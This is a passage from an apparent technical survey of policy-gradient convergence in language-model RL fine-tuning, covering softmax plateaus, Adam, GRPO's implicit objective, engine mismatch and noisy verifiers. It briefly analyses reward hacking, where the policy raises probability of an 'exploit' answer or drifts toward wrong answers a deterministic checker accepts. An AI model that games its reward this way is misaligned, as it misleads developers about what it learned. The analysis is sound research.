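Progress slows near the optimum because the gradient shrinks as the policy becomes deterministic. In the three-output example, integrating the exact gradient flow from the starting probabilities shows that the correct answer needs a total step length of about 8 to reach probability 0.9, about 60 to reach 0.99 and about 530 to reach 0.999. With a step size of 0.1, these are roughly 80, 600 and 5,300 updates.

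The constant c can cause a much longer delay at the beginning. If there are two outputs with rewards 0 and 1, and the better one starts with a small probability p, the exact gradient path brings it to probability one half after a total step length of about 1/(2p) + ln(1/p). This is 54 for p = 0.01, 506 for p = 0.001 and half a million for p = 0.000001. J hardly changes for most of this time, so a training curve would look as though the run had converged. Mei, Zhong and colleagues prove that the same plateaus occur with sampled gradients. They construct a problem in which the expected regret stays above 90% of the gap between the best two rewards for a number of updates inversely proportional to the best output's initial probability.

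Small initial probabilities are common when outputs are long. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.000027. With a separate logit for every answer, the two-output formula would give a total step length of about 19,000. In a language model, training on other answers also changes the probability of this one, so the delay could be much shorter or longer.

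Convergence can be even slower in tasks with many successive decisions. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) construct tasks in which the number of updates needed to converge grows at least exponentially with the effective length of the task, even with exact gradients. Convergence to the optimum is still guaranteed, but it would take more updates than any feasible run could perform.

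### Sampled gradients and vanishing noise

In practice, policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient from samples. On the quadratic objective of the previous section, noise of fixed variance keeps a run with a constant step size fluctuating around the optimum indefinitely. Mei, Zhong and colleagues prove that a softmax policy with separate logits avoids this problem because its sampling noise disappears as it approaches a deterministic policy.

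When the policy samples output y and receives reward R, the logit of y changes by α(1 − π(y))R, and the logit of every other output x changes by −απ(x)R. These changes are all small when y has probability close to 1, and they may be large when y is rare, but then they seldom occur. The expected squared length of the gradient estimate is therefore at most 4R_max²(1 − π_max), where R_max bounds |R| and π_max is the probability of the most likely output.

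If no two outputs have the same mean reward, this bound is at most a constant times the length of the exact gradient, ‖∇J‖. The curvature of J is at most 3‖∇J‖. In the classical proof, the expected loss from noise is proportional to α² times the curvature times the variance. Here that product is at most a constant times α²‖∇J‖², while the expected gain is proportional to α‖∇J‖². A small enough constant α makes the gain larger than the loss at every point of the run, so the step size never has to shrink.

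With K outputs and a smallest difference Δ between mean rewards, the proof uses a step size of

α = Δ²/(40 K^(3/2) R_max³).

For the three-output example, this is 0.0048. The run then converges almost surely to the best output, and the expected regret is at most C/t. C is large if the best output's probability is very low at some point in the run. The researchers corrected a mistake in the original proof of almost sure convergence by adding a bound on the accumulated noise.

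In practice the formula cannot set the step size, because Δ depends on the mean rewards, which are unknown before training. It also gives very small step sizes when two outputs have nearly equal mean rewards.

### Faster updates that commit to a poor output

Ordinary policy gradient is slow near deterministic policies, and two methods address this by rescaling the gradient. Natural policy gradient multiplies it by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix (or a generalised inverse when the matrix is singular). With separate logits, this adds αr(y) to the logit of every output y, and the regret falls exponentially if the rewards are exact. Normalised policy gradient divides the gradient by its length, so flat regions no longer slow the method down.

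Both methods can fail when outputs are sampled. *Beyond Variance Reduction* (Chung et al., 2020) shows that natural policy gradient can converge to the worse output even when there are only two outputs, called arms in the bandit literature.

Suppose two outputs have rewards 0.8 and 1 and start with equal probabilities. The natural update estimates the reward vector by dividing the sampled output's reward by its probability and entering zero for the other output. Each time the policy samples the poorer output, that output's logit rises by at least 0.8α. After k such samples in a row, the better output has probability at most e^(−0.8αk). These probabilities have a finite sum, so the policy has a positive probability of never sampling the better output. This probability is about 36% for α = 1 and about 0.05% for α = 0.1, though runs that sample both outputs at first can still commit to the poorer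 one later.

Shrinking the steps does not necessarily prevent this. Steps of 2/k satisfy both Robbins–Monro conditions, but after k consecutive samples of the poorer output, the better output has probability at most about k^(−1.6), and these probabilities also have a finite sum. The classical theorem does not apply here because dividing by a vanishing probability makes the variance of the update unbounded. But the example shows that satisfying the step-size conditions is not enough when the noise assumption fails.

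The ordinary gradient contains the extra factor 1 − π(y), which slows the policy's commitment to one output. If a run samples only the poorer output, the better output's probability eventually falls as 1/(1.6αk). These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the run samples the better output at some point with probability one. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this comparison. Natural and normalised updates with constant step sizes have a positive probability of sampling one output forever. Under the ordinary update, an output's probability cannot approach 1 faster than at a rate of 1/t, even if the policy is forced to sample that output every time.

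Subtracting a baseline, the exact expected reward J, from each sampled reward can repair natural policy gradient. The poorer output in the example then receives 0.8 − J, which is negative because J lies between 0.8 and 1, so sampling that output now makes it less likely. Mei, Zhong and colleagues note that this baseline restores the guarantee of reaching the best output. The theorem assumes that J is known exactly, but in practice one has to estimate it.

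Subtracting an estimated baseline can even slow learning. This happened in the same researchers' simulations of ordinary policy gradient with ten outputs, where the baseline was the running average of past rewards and the best output started with a probability of 2% or 3%. The policy mostly sampled a suboptimal output, so the baseline settled near that output's reward. When the best output appeared, its reward was only slightly above the baseline, so its logit rose by less than it would have without one.

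### Convergence at any constant step size

*Small steps no more* (2025) removes the upper limit on the step size for ordinary policy gradient. For one prompt with finitely many outputs, a separate logit for each output and bounded rewards, it proves almost sure convergence to the best output at any constant step size. The proof assumes no two outputs have the same mean reward. The classical argument doesn't apply to large steps, because J may fall on average from one update to the next, so the proof instead tracks how often the policy samples each output.

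The argument uses an extension of the Borel–Cantelli lemma to show that, with probability one, the policy samples an output infinitely often exactly when that output's probabilities over the run sum to infinity. This leads to the central lemma, that the policy cannot reach a point after which it samples only one output.

To see why, suppose that after some update the policy samples only output i. Every other output j then appears only finitely often, so the sum of its probabilities over all updates is finite. After that update, each change in j's logit has size απ(j)|R|. Since the rewards are bounded, these changes have a finite total, and j's logit stays bounded.

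The logit of i changes by α(1 − π(i))R each time. Since 1 − π(i) is the total probability of the finitely many other outputs, and each of their probabilities has a finite sum over time, the logit of i also stays bounded. When all logits are bounded, softmax keeps every probability above some positive number. Each output's probabilities then have an infinite sum, so the policy samples every output infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption. The step size is only a constant factor in these sums, so it does not affect whether they are finite.

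At least two outputs therefore appear infinitely often. It remains to show that the best output is one of them. Suppose it is not, and let i be the worst output that does appear infinitely often. The policy eventually gives almost all its probability to outputs that appear infinitely often, so J eventually exceeds the reward of i. The logit of i then falls on average, and a bound on the noise keeps it bounded above. The best output's logit is bounded below because the policy samples it only finitely often. Hence the ratio of i's probability to the best output's probability stays bounded. This is a contradiction, because i's probabilities have an infinite sum over the steps while the best output's have a finite one.

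Once the best output appears infinitely often, the proof eliminates the others in order of increasing reward. The worst output that keeps appearing has a reward below J, so its logit tends to minus infinity. This eventually lifts J above the reward of the next worst output, whose logit then falls too, and so on until only the best output has any probability left. The no-ties assumption ensures that the rewards can be strictly ordered here.

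Robertson, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Converges to Optimal Policies with Any Learning Rate*, strengthen the central lemma to show that the policy samples every output infinitely often. They also drop the no-ties assumption and extend the theorem to tasks with a fixed maximum number of successive decisions, such as writing a text of limited length when each token counts as a decision.

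The guarantee concerns an infinite run, and with large steps convergence can take impractically long. Consider the earlier example of two outputs with rewards 0.8 and 1, now with equal initial probabilities and a step size of 100. If the policy samples the poorer output first, that output's logit rises to 80 above the other's. The better output then has a probability of about 10^(−35), so although the run will almost surely recover, it won't do so within any practical number of samples.

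The simulations in *Small steps no more* show the same behaviour on a smaller scale. They use four outputs with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, for which the earlier theorem would have allowed a step size of only about 0.00007. With step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. One run in ten with a step size of 100, and three in ten with a step size of 1,000, stayed far from the optimum for most or all of the million updates. Most of the other runs with these large step sizes ended closer to the optimum than the runs with smaller ones.

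### Outputs that share parameters

Every global convergence result so far assumes that each output's logit is a separate parameter, but a language model's outputs share parameters. The simplest way to represent this sharing is to give each output y a fixed feature vector φ_y and set its logit to the inner product ⟨φ_y, θ⟩. If there are fewer parameters than outputs, gradient ascent can get stuck at a suboptimal policy.

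*Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two parameters, a and b, and four outputs, whose rewards are 9, 8, 7 and 6. The logits are −2b, b, −a and 2a. The paper's run followed the exact gradient and ended at the output with reward 8.

We can check by hand that such a trap exists. The best output can dominate only if b is negative, since otherwise its logit is no higher than that of the output with reward 8. Any path from positive to negative b must cross the line b = 0, where J is never more than about 7.66. Suppose the run starts at a = 0 and b = 3, where the output with reward 8 has probability 0.91 and J is 7.86. If the steps are small enough that J does not fall along the way, the run can never cross the line, even if the step sizes satisfy both Robbins–Monro conditions. The gradient is exact and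 Lipschitz and the rewards are bounded, so all the classical hypotheses hold, but the run never reaches the best policy.

Natural policy gradient does reach the best output in this example. Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact rewards, it does so from every starting point if and only if the least-squares linear fit to the rewards ranks the best output first. If the logits are changed to −a, −2b, b and 2a, natural policy gradient fails and ordinary policy gradient succeeds. The fit is about equally poor in both versions, so its overall accuracy does not predict which method will work.

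For ordinary policy gradient, the same paper proposed two conditions: some choice of θ must rank the outputs in the order of their rewards, and each output's feature vector must have a larger inner product with itself than with any other output's. Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, report a counterexample showing that these conditions are not enough. They replace them with a condition on how updates for some outputs affect others. Let y* be the best output. For any outputs i, j and k such that i has a higher reward than both j and k, they require

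⟨φ_i − φ_j, φ_{y*} − φ_k⟩ ≥ 0,

with strict inequality if i is the best output or if j and k are the same. In other words, moving the parameters so as to favour i over the worse output j must not lower the best output's logit relative to k. Separate logits always satisfy this condition.

Another of their examples shows that a perfect fit to the rewards does not guarantee convergence to the best output. Three outputs have features (8, 0), (2, 5) and (2, 1) and rewards 12, 8 and 4, which θ = (1.5, 1) reproduces exactly. But favouring the middle output over the worst moves θ in the direction (0, 4), and adding that vector to θ lowers the best output's logit by 4 relative to the worst output's. From some starting points, exact gradient ascent never converges to the best output.

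Lin and colleagues prove that, under their feature condition and the no-ties assumption, ordinary policy gradient with sampled outputs converges almost surely to the best output at any constant step size. They warn that convergence may still take exponentially long in the worst case. The feature condition is hard to verify in practice because it depends on the ranking of all outputs by reward.

The Robbins–Monro conditions are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for policy gradient to reach the best policy. With separate logits, it succeeds with constant steps, which violate the conditions, and runs with shared features can fail even when they satisfy them. The outcome depends on how the parameters link the outputs to one another, and in a neural network these links change as the weights change. Lin and colleagues leave nonlinear models to future work. Zhang and colleagues mention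 global results for overparameterised neural networks, which have far more parameters than they need, but count these among several special settings. None of the theorems above covers fine-tuning a large language model, so even with a perfect reward, evidence that such a run gets close to the best policy has to come from experiments.

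## Whether language-model fine-tuning meets the conditions

The Robbins–Monro conditions do not guarantee that fine-tuning a language model converges, even to a stationary point of its training reward. Real runs differ from what the classical theorem assumes in their step sizes, optimiser, objective and samples. Some of these differences would fade if the steps shrank towards zero, but others would remain at any step size.

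### Finite runs and constant learning rates

No finite run can satisfy or violate the two conditions. Someone who stops after 1,000 updates could have continued with steps of 1/n or with constant steps, and the model at update 1,000 would be the same either way.

Over a finite run, steps that satisfy the conditions can do worse than steps that don't. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares several step-size rules on one noisy recursion. After 20,000 updates, the error is 1.71 with steps of 1/n, 0.17 with a constant step of 0.05, and 0.045 with steps of 1/n^0.7, which do best. Both decaying rules satisfy the conditions, but the 1/n steps add up to only about 10 over the run, while the 1/n^0.7 steps add up to about 62.

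In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models on about 13,000 mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers to each of 64 problems per update. Their default was a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Cosine and linear decay are common elsewhere in deep learning, but both need a planned end point, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the useful length of a reinforcement learning run is hard to predict.

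The finite-run bound derived earlier, with its noise floor of ηLσ², is the relevant guarantee for a run with a constant step size η. Nobody knows the Lipschitz constant L or the noise variance σ² for a large language model, so we cannot use the bound to tell whether a step size of 10⁻⁶ is small enough. The bound also assumes that each update is η times an unbiased gradient estimate, which is rarely true in practice.

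### Adam's rescaled steps

Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimiser that gives every parameter its own effective step size. It keeps a running average m of recent gradient estimates g and another, v, of their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,

θ ← θ + α m/(√v + ε).

The operations apply to each parameter separately, and Adam corrects both averages for the bias from starting at zero. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

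Adam's average update need not be zero where the gradient is zero. This is because v includes the current sample, so Adam divides the noise by a quantity that depends on that noise. If the scales were fixed in advance, rescaling would be harmless, since the average update would still be zero exactly where the gradient is zero.

In the extreme case where β₁ = β₂ = 0 and ε is negligible, Adam moves each parameter by α in the direction of the sign of g. Suppose g is 10 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its average is 0.1, so the parameter should rise, but Adam lowers it by 0.8α on average. A smaller α slows this movement but does not reverse it. With β₂ = 0.999, v averages over roughly a thousand updates, so a single sample hardly affects it and the average update is much less distorted.

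*Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) describes the effect using the "Adam vector field", which is essentially Adam's average update at fixed parameters. Adam typically converges to points where this field is zero, and these are generally not stationary points of the objective. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) proves rates of convergence to such points when the field satisfies a local monotonicity condition.

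A recent theorem gives an explicit noise floor. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AdamPM*, study a version of Adam that saves memory by sharing v among groups of neighbouring parameters. Groups of one give ordinary Adam. They assume a Lipschitz gradient of length at most C, an objective bounded in the direction of optimisation, and unbiased noise with variance at most σ². For steps of η₀/√t they prove that

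min over t ≤ T of E‖∇J(θ_t)‖² ≤ K(1 + log T)/√T + (3 + 4C/ε)σ²,

where K does not depend on T. The first term vanishes as the run gets longer. The second remains even though the steps tend to zero, whereas for plain gradient steps on the same schedule the whole bound would vanish.

This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that Adam stops short of a stationary point. It also gives little information at practical settings. Ji and colleagues use ε = 10⁻⁸ in their pre-training runs. If C is 1, the floor is then about 400 million times σ², while the squared gradient is assumed to be at most 1. The bound is therefore informative only if σ² is below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. Ji and colleagues can remove the floor by assuming that the noise shrinks with the gradient, but with the same values of C and ε, the noise would have to be less than about 1/40,000 of the gradient's length.

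*Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) provides more direct evidence, reporting experiments where Adam reaches only a neighbourhood of the stationary points despite diminishing steps. It also reviews a counterexample by Reddi and colleagues, who showed that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the usual settings, there is a problem on which Adam converges to a suboptimal point. The problem depends on the chosen settings, so a given problem may still have settings that work. *Convergence and Dynamical Behavior of the ADAM Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2018) gives sufficient conditions for Adam to converge almost surely to stationary points. Adam can therefore converge, but it needs more than the two step-size conditions.

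### The objective that GRPO maximises

Even if plain gradient steps replaced Adam, one would still need to establish which objective the gradient belongs to. GRPO changes the objective by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

Take one prompt with rewards of 0 or 1, and let p be the probability that the policy answers correctly. The expected reward is p, and the ordinary policy gradient is ∇p. In a large group, the mean reward is close to p and the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). The expected GRPO update is therefore

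E[ (r − p)/√(p(1 − p)) × ∇log π ] = ∇p/√(p(1 − p)).

The derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) with respect to p is

2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)),

so by the chain rule the update is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p). Over many prompts, GRPO maximises the average of this quantity instead of the average success rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, obtain the same function in the same idealised case.

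They also derive the objective for groups of finite size. When the success rate p is 1%, the large-group formula multiplies ∇p by about 10, but the finite-group formula multiplies it by only about 2.6 for a group of eight. As p approaches 0 or 1, the multiplier for a group of G answers approaches √(G − 1) instead of growing without limit. With groups of two, GRPO has the same expected gradient as REINFORCE, because the rewards for one correct and one incorrect answer always have the same standard deviation.

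For a single prompt, the transformation does not change the best policy, because 2·arcsin(√p) increases with p. Davis and Recht point out that the same holds for many prompts if the model is expressive enough to answer all of them correctly with probability 1. Otherwise the two objectives can have different best policies. Suppose a model can reach success rates on two prompts of either 90% and 60% or 99% and 50%. The first option has the higher average, 75% against 74.5%, but the second scores higher on GRPO's objective, 2.26 against 2.14, because the transformation magnifies differences near 0 and 1.

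Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards within each group, as GRPO does, has a more serious effect when outcomes are random. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probabilities of uncertain events. Models trained with GRPO became extremely overconfident, while those trained with PPO, a leave-one-out baseline, or GRPO without the division made well-calibrated predictions.

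A small calculation suggests why. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time, the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, and all answers in a group face the same outcome. If the model predicts the event with probability q, the reward's slope is 1/q when the event happens and −1/(1 − q) when it doesn't, so the average slope is zero at the correct prediction, q = 0.9. When the predictions in a group are close together, dividing by the group's standard deviation leaves only the sign of the slope. The average is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 at every q, which drives the prediction towards 1.

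GRPO's changed objective does not by itself prevent convergence. If each update samples a fresh group, the expected update equals the gradient of the finite-group objective. If the policy's score functions are also bounded and Lipschitz, plain gradient steps with step sizes that satisfy both Robbins–Monro conditions would make this gradient tend to zero, though possibly at a policy that is not a stationary point of average success.

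### Clipping and old samples

Most implementations reuse samples across updates. When PPO or GRPO takes several steps on one batch, clipping has no effect on the first step because every probability ratio is still 1. On later steps, weighting by the ratio would correct for the change in policy if the ratio covered the whole output, but clipping removes some terms and so biases the gradient.

Suppose each output in the three-output example is a single token and the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2. If the exploit's probability rises from 0.010 to 0.013 during a batch and the correct answer's rises from 0.390 to 0.395, the exploit's ratio becomes 1.3. Its advantage is positive, so clipping removes its term from the gradient, and the expected gradient on its logit drops from about 0.0087 to less than 0.0001. This effect lasts only until the next batch, when the new probability becomes the baseline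 for the ratio.

Samples can also be old when training is asynchronous, with one set of machines generating answers from an earlier copy of the model while another updates the parameters. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each term by the ratio of the current probability to the sampling probability. For long answers, the ratio of whole-sequence probabilities can be extreme, so implementations cap it or discard extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues note that both remedies bring back bias.

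Step sizes that shrink to zero would largely remove the bias from old samples, but with a constant learning rate the bias persists. If every sample is at most k updates old and the updates have bounded size, the policy has moved by at most about kα since the sample was drawn, and the bias is roughly proportional to kα. Each update scales this bias by α, so its accumulated effect is roughly proportional to k Σ α², which is finite under the second Robbins–Monro condition.

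A bias of fixed size is harder to handle. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* studies a recursion in which each update adds an expected error proportional to the step size. The Robbins–Monro conditions keep the recursion near a bounded interval when there is no randomness, but the paper constructs a random example with steps of (n + 1)^(−3/4) that is almost surely unbounded.

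### Two engines for one model

One source of such bias is the software. Developers usually generate answers with a fast inference engine and compute gradients with a separate training engine. The two engines add numbers in different orders and round at every step, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the parameters are identical.

If the inference engine samples from μ and the trainer differentiates π, the average of ∇log π under μ is no longer zero, so the baseline changes the expected gradient. In the three-output example, suppose the trainer gives the exploit a probability of 0.01 and the weak answer 0.60, but the sampler gives them 0.02 and 0.59. With the trainer's J_P as the baseline, the expected gradient for the exploit's logit roughly doubles, from 0.0068 to 0.0135.

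Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and saw its validation accuracy collapse near update 300, just as the mismatch between the two engines' probabilities grew. The run took only one update per batch, so reused samples could not have caused the collapse. The length of the gradient estimate was also growing, although one would expect the true gradient to shrink as the model fits its training data. Of the importance-sampling corrections they tried, only a cap on each token's ratio prevented the collapse.

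Reducing the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ suppressed the mismatch. The run learned more slowly, then improved suddenly around update 1,500. By then its total step length was only half what the faster run had covered when it collapsed, so the number of updates alone is a poor way to compare the two. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the slower run was not just a slowed-down version of the faster one, because the faster run improved steadily before it collapsed, without a sudden jump.

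Their explanation starts from answer length. For rewards of 0 or 1, they prove that the mismatch biases the gradient by at most a constant times T², where T is the number of tokens. Near update 100, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, which multiplies this bound by 9 to 16, though the actual bias may have been smaller than the bound.

They use the surge in length to time cuts in the learning rate, halving it at a fixed interval until it reaches 10% of its starting value. The interval is about 1.8 times the number of updates before the surge. In the 4B model, the surge came near update 110. Intervals of 125 and 204 updates kept training stable, while an interval of 250 only delayed the collapse. In an 8B model, the surge came at update 90, and an interval of 160 worked best of the three they tried. The factor of 1.8 comes from a few settings on two related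 models, and other models may need a different one.

The halving rule doesn't satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions either. If training continued forever, the rule's constant floor would violate the second condition. Without the floor, the rule would violate the first, because halving the rate every 204 updates would keep the sum of the step sizes from exceeding 408 times the initial rate.

Zhang and colleagues justify smaller steps with the inequality from the classical proof, adding terms for bias. This argument supports their rule as a way to reduce noise. But the main effect of bias is proportional to η, like the gain from the true gradient, so smaller steps do not reduce it relative to the gain. If smaller steps stabilise training by reducing bias, they must do so indirectly, for example by keeping the parameters away from regions where the mismatch is large, as Zhang and colleagues hypothesise.

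### A fixed discrepancy and a growing lag

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effect of the engines from that of old parameters. They run the training engine once more with the sampler's parameters, which splits the error for each sampled token exactly:

log π_new − log μ = (log π_new − log π_old) + (log π_old − log μ).

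The first bracket is the policy lag, which comes from updates made since the sampler last received new parameters. The second is the numerical difference between the two engines when they run the same parameters.

Researchers trained two small Qwen3 models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, for 40 updates, using plain stochastic gradient steps instead of Adam. One sampler used low-precision arithmetic to enlarge the numerical discrepancy between sampler and trainer. Another kept the initial parameters throughout, so it could fall further behind the model being trained. They ran each configuration three times and compared the models with ones trained on fresh samples from a standard-precision engine.

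The numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 nats (natural-log units) per token, while the lag grew by two orders of magnitude. Lag can feed on itself because it biases the next update, which moves the trainer further from the sampler. If Δ is the total movement since the last synchronisation, g the ordinary gradient and MΔ the size of the bias to first order, then

Δ_{k+1} ≈ (I − ηM)Δ_k + ηg.

In any direction where M has a negative eigenvalue, the existing movement grows at every update. To second order, the total movement after k updates depends on η and k only through their product ηk. When Li and colleagues plotted their runs against ηk, those at half the learning rate followed the same curves. A smaller learning rate therefore only delays the growth while the sampler is frozen. Copying the new parameters to the sampler resets the lag to zero.

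In the results for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the remedy depends strongly on the source of the mismatch. Deviation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the fresh-sample model, divided by the typical divergence between two independent fresh-sample runs, so a value near 1 is only ordinary variation between runs. Score centering subtracts the sampler's average of ∇log π at each token. Accuracy was 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training on fresh samples.

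| Correction | Low-precision sampler: deviation | Accuracy | Old parameters: deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Both | 1.11 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

Score centering fully repaired the damage from low precision but not from old parameters. PPO's clipping did not help with old parameters when it used ratios relative to the trainer's policy just before each batch, which leave out all the lag accumulated by then. In that case, the deviation reached 699 and accuracy fell to zero.

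Li and colleagues propose a correction that centres the numerical discrepancy, clips the lag relative to the sampler's parameters, and updates the sampler when the importance weights become too uneven. With this correction, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 51.9% accuracy, compared with 57.6% with fresh samples and 0.5% with importance sampling alone. Without the sampler updates, two of three runs fell below their initial accuracy, even though their measured deviation stayed near 1. The measurement used text from the old sampler, which rarely reached the situations where the new policy had gone wrong.

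Numerical mismatch grew in Zhang and colleagues' runs but stayed constant in Li and colleagues'. Training length may explain the difference. Li and colleagues deliberately studied only 40 updates, whereas the 4B model collapsed at update 300, so their constant mismatch is weak evidence about long runs.

The model that users receive runs on the inference engine, and it may not improve even when the training policy improves at every update. In *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) write the change in the deployed policy's reward as the change in the training policy's reward plus the change in the gap between the two rewards. If the training policy's success rate rises by 0.5 percentage points but the deployed policy goes from 1 point behind it to 2 points behind, the deployed policy gets 0.5 points worse. Liang and colleagues therefore estimate this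 gap at each update and return to the previous checkpoint if the estimate is too unfavourable.

### Convergence theorems for GRPO

Recent papers prove convergence theorems for GRPO, but they assume away most of these difficulties. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, treat division by the standard deviation of the rewards as an adaptive step size. The curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most proportional to p(1 − p), so GRPO takes larger steps where the objective is flatter. With a suitable constant step size, they bound the smallest expected squared gradient for each prompt by a constant divided by the number of updates. This bound is tighter than their bound for REINFORCE when the standard deviation averages less than 0.4 over prompts and updates. A prompt's standard deviation is below 0.4 when its success rate is under 20% or over 80%.

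The theorem uses exact gradients for each sampled prompt, so it omits the noise from sampling answers. It also assumes that every prompt has only one correct output and that logits are linear in fixed features. The features of different prompts must be orthogonal, so an update on one prompt doesn't change the model's answers to any other. Ge and colleagues support this assumption with measurements showing that gradients for different prompts were nearly orthogonal early in training, though the coupling grew later. Taken literally, the orthogonality assumption rules out generalisation from one problem to another, which is a large part of why developers fine-tune models.

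The conclusion also concerns only stationary points, and a softmax policy can be close to one while failing nearly every time.

Yu, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation*, apply the ODE method to a version of GRPO that trains two policies together, one that fills in forms and one that decides whether to challenge the entries. Under what they call standard stochastic-approximation assumptions, the updates follow an ODE in which each policy moves up the gradient of its own objective. Every isolated, asymptotically stable limit point is then stationary for both policies. Showing that such a point is even a local equilibrium, where neither policy could gain from a small change of its own, requires a further assumption.

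The theorem depends mainly on its stochastic-approximation assumptions, which the reported experiments do not test. On a tax-form benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version reached 57% accuracy, compared with 53% before training and 55% for the best alternative that trained only one policy. These figures suggest that the method is useful, but a finite run can raise accuracy even if its updates would never converge.

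## Reward error as a gradient bias that step sizes do not remove

The proxy objective is the true objective plus the average reward error, J_P = J_T + E[δ]. Taking gradients gives

∇J_P(θ) = ∇J_T(θ) + b(θ), with b(θ) = ∇E[δ(x, y)] = E[ δ(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x) ].

The last step uses the REINFORCE identity with δ in place of the reward. A REINFORCE estimate computed from the proxy reward is unbiased for the gradient of the proxy objective, but has bias b(θ) for the gradient of the true objective. In practice, old samples and rounding errors add other biases to fine-tuning, but b(θ) remains even with fresh samples and exact arithmetic.

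Reward error biases the gradient only when it differs between answers to the same prompt, because an error shared by all of them acts as a baseline. Larger batches do not remove this bias, because they bring the estimate closer to ∇J_P, the gradient of the proxy objective, rather than to the gradient of the true objective.

### Random scoring errors

Suppose instead that the score is the true reward plus a random error with mean zero for every output. Then b(θ) is zero, and the error adds only noise. Step sizes that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions average out this noise.

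A checker that makes random mistakes on right-or-wrong answers is almost as harmless. Let the true reward be 0 or 1, and suppose the checker accepts each wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects each correct one with probability ρ₁. A wrong answer then has an average score of ρ₀ and a correct one 1 − ρ₁, so the expected score is

ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) r_T.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The constant term ρ₀ drops out of the gradient, so ∇J_P = (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)∇J_T. The bias, −(ρ₀ + ρ₁)∇J_T, lies along the true gradient and changes only its length. The paper's main simulations use ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, which makes the proxy gradient 70% as long as the true one. The step sizes must then sum to about 43% more for a run to travel equally far along the averaged path.

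If ρ₀ + ρ₁ exceeds 1, the gradient points in the wrong direction. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) study this threshold for GRPO in a simplified model that groups answers into good and bad. In that model, the share of bad answers tends to zero when ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1 and to one when it is above 1. They observed the same reversal when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial noise.

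They conclude that on the right side of the threshold, noise affects the speed of learning but not its outcome. The slowdown can exceed a constant factor. In their model, the share of bad answers eventually falls as 1/t² after t updates if the checker never rejects a correct answer, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does. The rates differ because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Without false rejections, this standard deviation shrinks as the answers improve, which enlarges the updates, but false rejections keep it from shrinking.

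### Errors that depend on the output

These results require the same ρ₀ for every wrong answer and the same ρ₁ for every correct one. If the rates vary only between prompts, each prompt's gradient gets its own scale factor, which changes the prompts' relative weights in the total gradient. If ρ₀ varies between wrong answers to the same prompt, the policy can raise its score by moving from wrong answers the checker usually rejects to wrong answers it usually accepts.

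Many checkers are deterministic programs, so their error rate is an average over answers. If a test suite accepts 10% of a model's wrong answers, it accepts those same answers every time. Training can make them more common, which raises the error rate even though the test suite hasn't changed. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may drift during training, in which case their formula gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

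Cai and colleagues tested a checker whose error rate depended on the format of the answer. It accepted 20% of wrong answers, and rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. It always made the same decision about the same solution. The two rates never summed to more than 0.65, so under the constant-rate formula the errors would only slow learning. But the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it. Two methods that correct for the estimated error rates reached 31.2% and 31.9%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the corrections, because the corrected runs also bypassed GRPO's normalisation, which would have cancelled one of the corrections.

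Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compare several kinds of error more systematically in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Training with an exact checker raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. Random errors at rates of 20% or 50% delayed learning but barely changed the final accuracy.

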